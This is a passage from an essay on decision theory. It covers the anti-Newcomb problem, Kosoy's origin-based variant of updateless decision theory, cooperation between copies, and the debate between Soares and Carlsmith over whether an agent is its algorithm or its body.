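So no theory can do as well as every other theory on all decision-determined problems. The anti-Newcomb problem counts against UDT only to the extent that agents are likely to face problems like it, and Kosoy said she had no specific realistic case in mind.

### Copies with different origins

An agent could also try to escape the anti-Newcomb problem by identifying only with programs whose source code exactly matches its own. In the discussion of *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a commenter imagined two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, that are identical except for a comment line giving the program's name. The predictor announces that it simulated Alice. Bob sees that his code is different, so he takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. But if Bob treats Alice as a different agent because of a comment line, the two may also defect against each other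 in the prisoner's dilemma.

The commenter answered that Bob should compare inputs as well as code. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alice examines Bob's code while Bob examines Alice's, so their situations are symmetric and they cooperate. In the box game, the simulated Alice examines her own code, but Bob examines someone else's. Bob can therefore treat Alice as running the same algorithm on a different input. Comparing inputs doesn't help if the predictor reveals only that it simulated some TDT agent, because then Bob can't tell whether he is in the simulation.

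A critic of Kosoy's proposal argued that agents that identify themselves by their origin would fail to cooperate with copies of themselves. Kosoy replied that two such agents will cooperate if their precursors are symmetric, because supposing that one precursor built a cooperator implies that the other did too. The version with a time limit can also cooperate with an ordinary UDT agent, by choosing a UDT agent as π. Kosoy accepted that her agents may defect against a copy that exists by coincidence, but she considered this correct because a precursor gains nothing by building an agent that cooperates with a program the precursor's choice doesn't affect.

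Wei Dai applied this to a human-built AI system that meets an alien-built one in space. Each must decide whether to build up its arms. If both systems follow Kosoy's theory, the human-built one should hold back only if its designer's reasoning is closely enough related to the alien designer's. Under UDT, only the two systems' own reasoning matters.

The same difference appears in a puzzle listed as open in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023). A population consists mostly of UDT agents, with a few CDT agents that nobody can identify, and random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once. Suppose 90% of the agents follow UDT and cooperate, while the rest follow CDT and defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a UDT agent averages 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and a CDT agent averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. A maker who adds one agent to this population does better with a CDT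 agent, provided the other makers' choices don't depend on this one. If every maker treats the others' choices as fixed, they all build defectors and each agent gets 1.

### A successor that can simulate its maker

Dai raised a more technical objection to Kosoy's formulas. An AI system may have far more computing power than its precursor, in which case it could simulate the precursor and learn exactly which program the precursor produced. Supposing that the precursor produced any other program would then contradict what the system knows, so the system would again have to reason from impossible suppositions. Dai had hoped a decision theory could avoid this.

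Kosoy suggested evaluating the expected values with only about as much computing power as the precursor had. The precursor can't simulate itself, so its output is still uncertain at that level. The successor can use its extra power to compare more programs and to run the one it chooses. This might work, but it depends on a definition of expected value under logical uncertainty, which the formulas assume. Kosoy conceded that these expected values were mostly wishful thinking so far. Without a definition, she could argue that her agents would behave in certain ways but couldn't prove it.

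### Agents that cannot read their own code

Humans can't read their own source code, and how they should reason about the logical connections between their choices and other people's is still an open problem according to Dai (2023). Kosoy's variants without quining don't need the code, but they need a model of whatever produced the person, and it is unclear what that would be.

Dai had earlier considered letting people identify themselves by their experiences and memories. A person would then ask what follows if everyone with the same experiences acts a certain way. But one of two agents with the same memories could have hidden software that makes it defect, so identical experiences don't guarantee identical choices. The critic who gave this example suggested looking at the line of reasoning instead. Someone tempted to defect could ask whether the other player would think of the same argument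 and find it convincing.

In reply to Dai's 2023 post, Kosoy suggested that humans may have something like unconscious access to their source code, since people seem to have an intuitive sense of which minds count as themselves. She has also argued that a written procedure can use quining to refer to its own text, so a person only has to follow it. This would work for someone who follows the procedure faithfully, but other people share the resulting choice only if they follow it too.

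People already make rough judgements of this kind without code. They tell one another to vote because democracy would fail if everyone stayed at home, although one person's vote has almost no effect on whether others vote. One reader of Dai's post inferred from this that knowing something about people's origins is enough to detect such connections with some probability.

### The algorithm and its instances

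If several bodies run the same algorithm, which of them is the agent? *Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith 2021) considers someone who can decide what a distant copy writes on a whiteboard, which seems almost like magic. Nate Soares's commentary on the essay, *Notes on Can you control the past*, attributes this impression to the assumption that "you" refers to a single body. Soares thinks that if two identical people in identical rooms have seen the same things, there is no further fact about which one is you: "You are the pattern, not the meat." Whatever the pattern does happens in both rooms, and the two become different people only when they observe different things.

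In Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs only the player's procedure for this one choice, not the whole pattern. The stag hunters also shared only this kind of procedure. Soares compares this to two calculators. Someone uses the first to check whether 7 divides 1331, and bets on the answer. Later, someone else uses the second to check whether 1331 is prime, which includes dividing it by 7. It would be odd to say that the longer calculation caused the bet. Likewise, Soares says that the algorithm he and the predictor both ran controls what is in the opaque box, and that he doesn't, since he is a longer calculation that contains that algorithm.

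Carlsmith identifies with his whole self and expects the idea to keep feeling magical. He asked whether Soares doesn't control the output of his own algorithm, and thought much of their disagreement might be about the best way to describe things. Soares granted that people who are still undecided about Newcomb's problem put much more of themselves into the choice.

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Vladimir Nesov gave another reason not to identify an agent with one body. An agent's policy determines which instances of it exist, as well as what they do. In his example, copies of an agent are in rooms numbered 1 to 5, and each copy writes a whole number on a blackboard. A room has a copy in it only if the room's number differs from the written number by at most 1. If the algorithm writes 3, there are copies in rooms 2, 3 and 4. If it writes 7, all the rooms are empty. An agent that listed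 its copies before choosing a number would be treating the list as fixed, although the list depends on the number.

Parfit's hitchhiker, a standard case in decision theory, works in a similar way. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and takes him to the city only if he predicts that the man will pay him $10,000 on arrival. Once the man reaches a cash machine in the city, paying seems to gain him nothing. Soares argues that if the driver's prediction was accurate, a man who wouldn't pay would have died in the desert, so paying costs $10,000 and saves his life. Carlsmith imagines a critic who finds this metaphysically wrong, because the man is already in the city and nothing he does now can change that. Soares considers this objection legitimate, but not the more common one that the man is giving up a guaranteed $10,000.

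Nesov adds that an agent that sees itself as an algorithm must still decide which algorithm it is. Some of its instances may be unable to run a very elaborate one. For example, if a predictor has only a small computer, an agent that thinks for too long loses its influence over the prediction. A single body can also run different algorithms at different times, as when a UDT agent rewrites itself before the anti-Newcomb problem and then takes both boxes.
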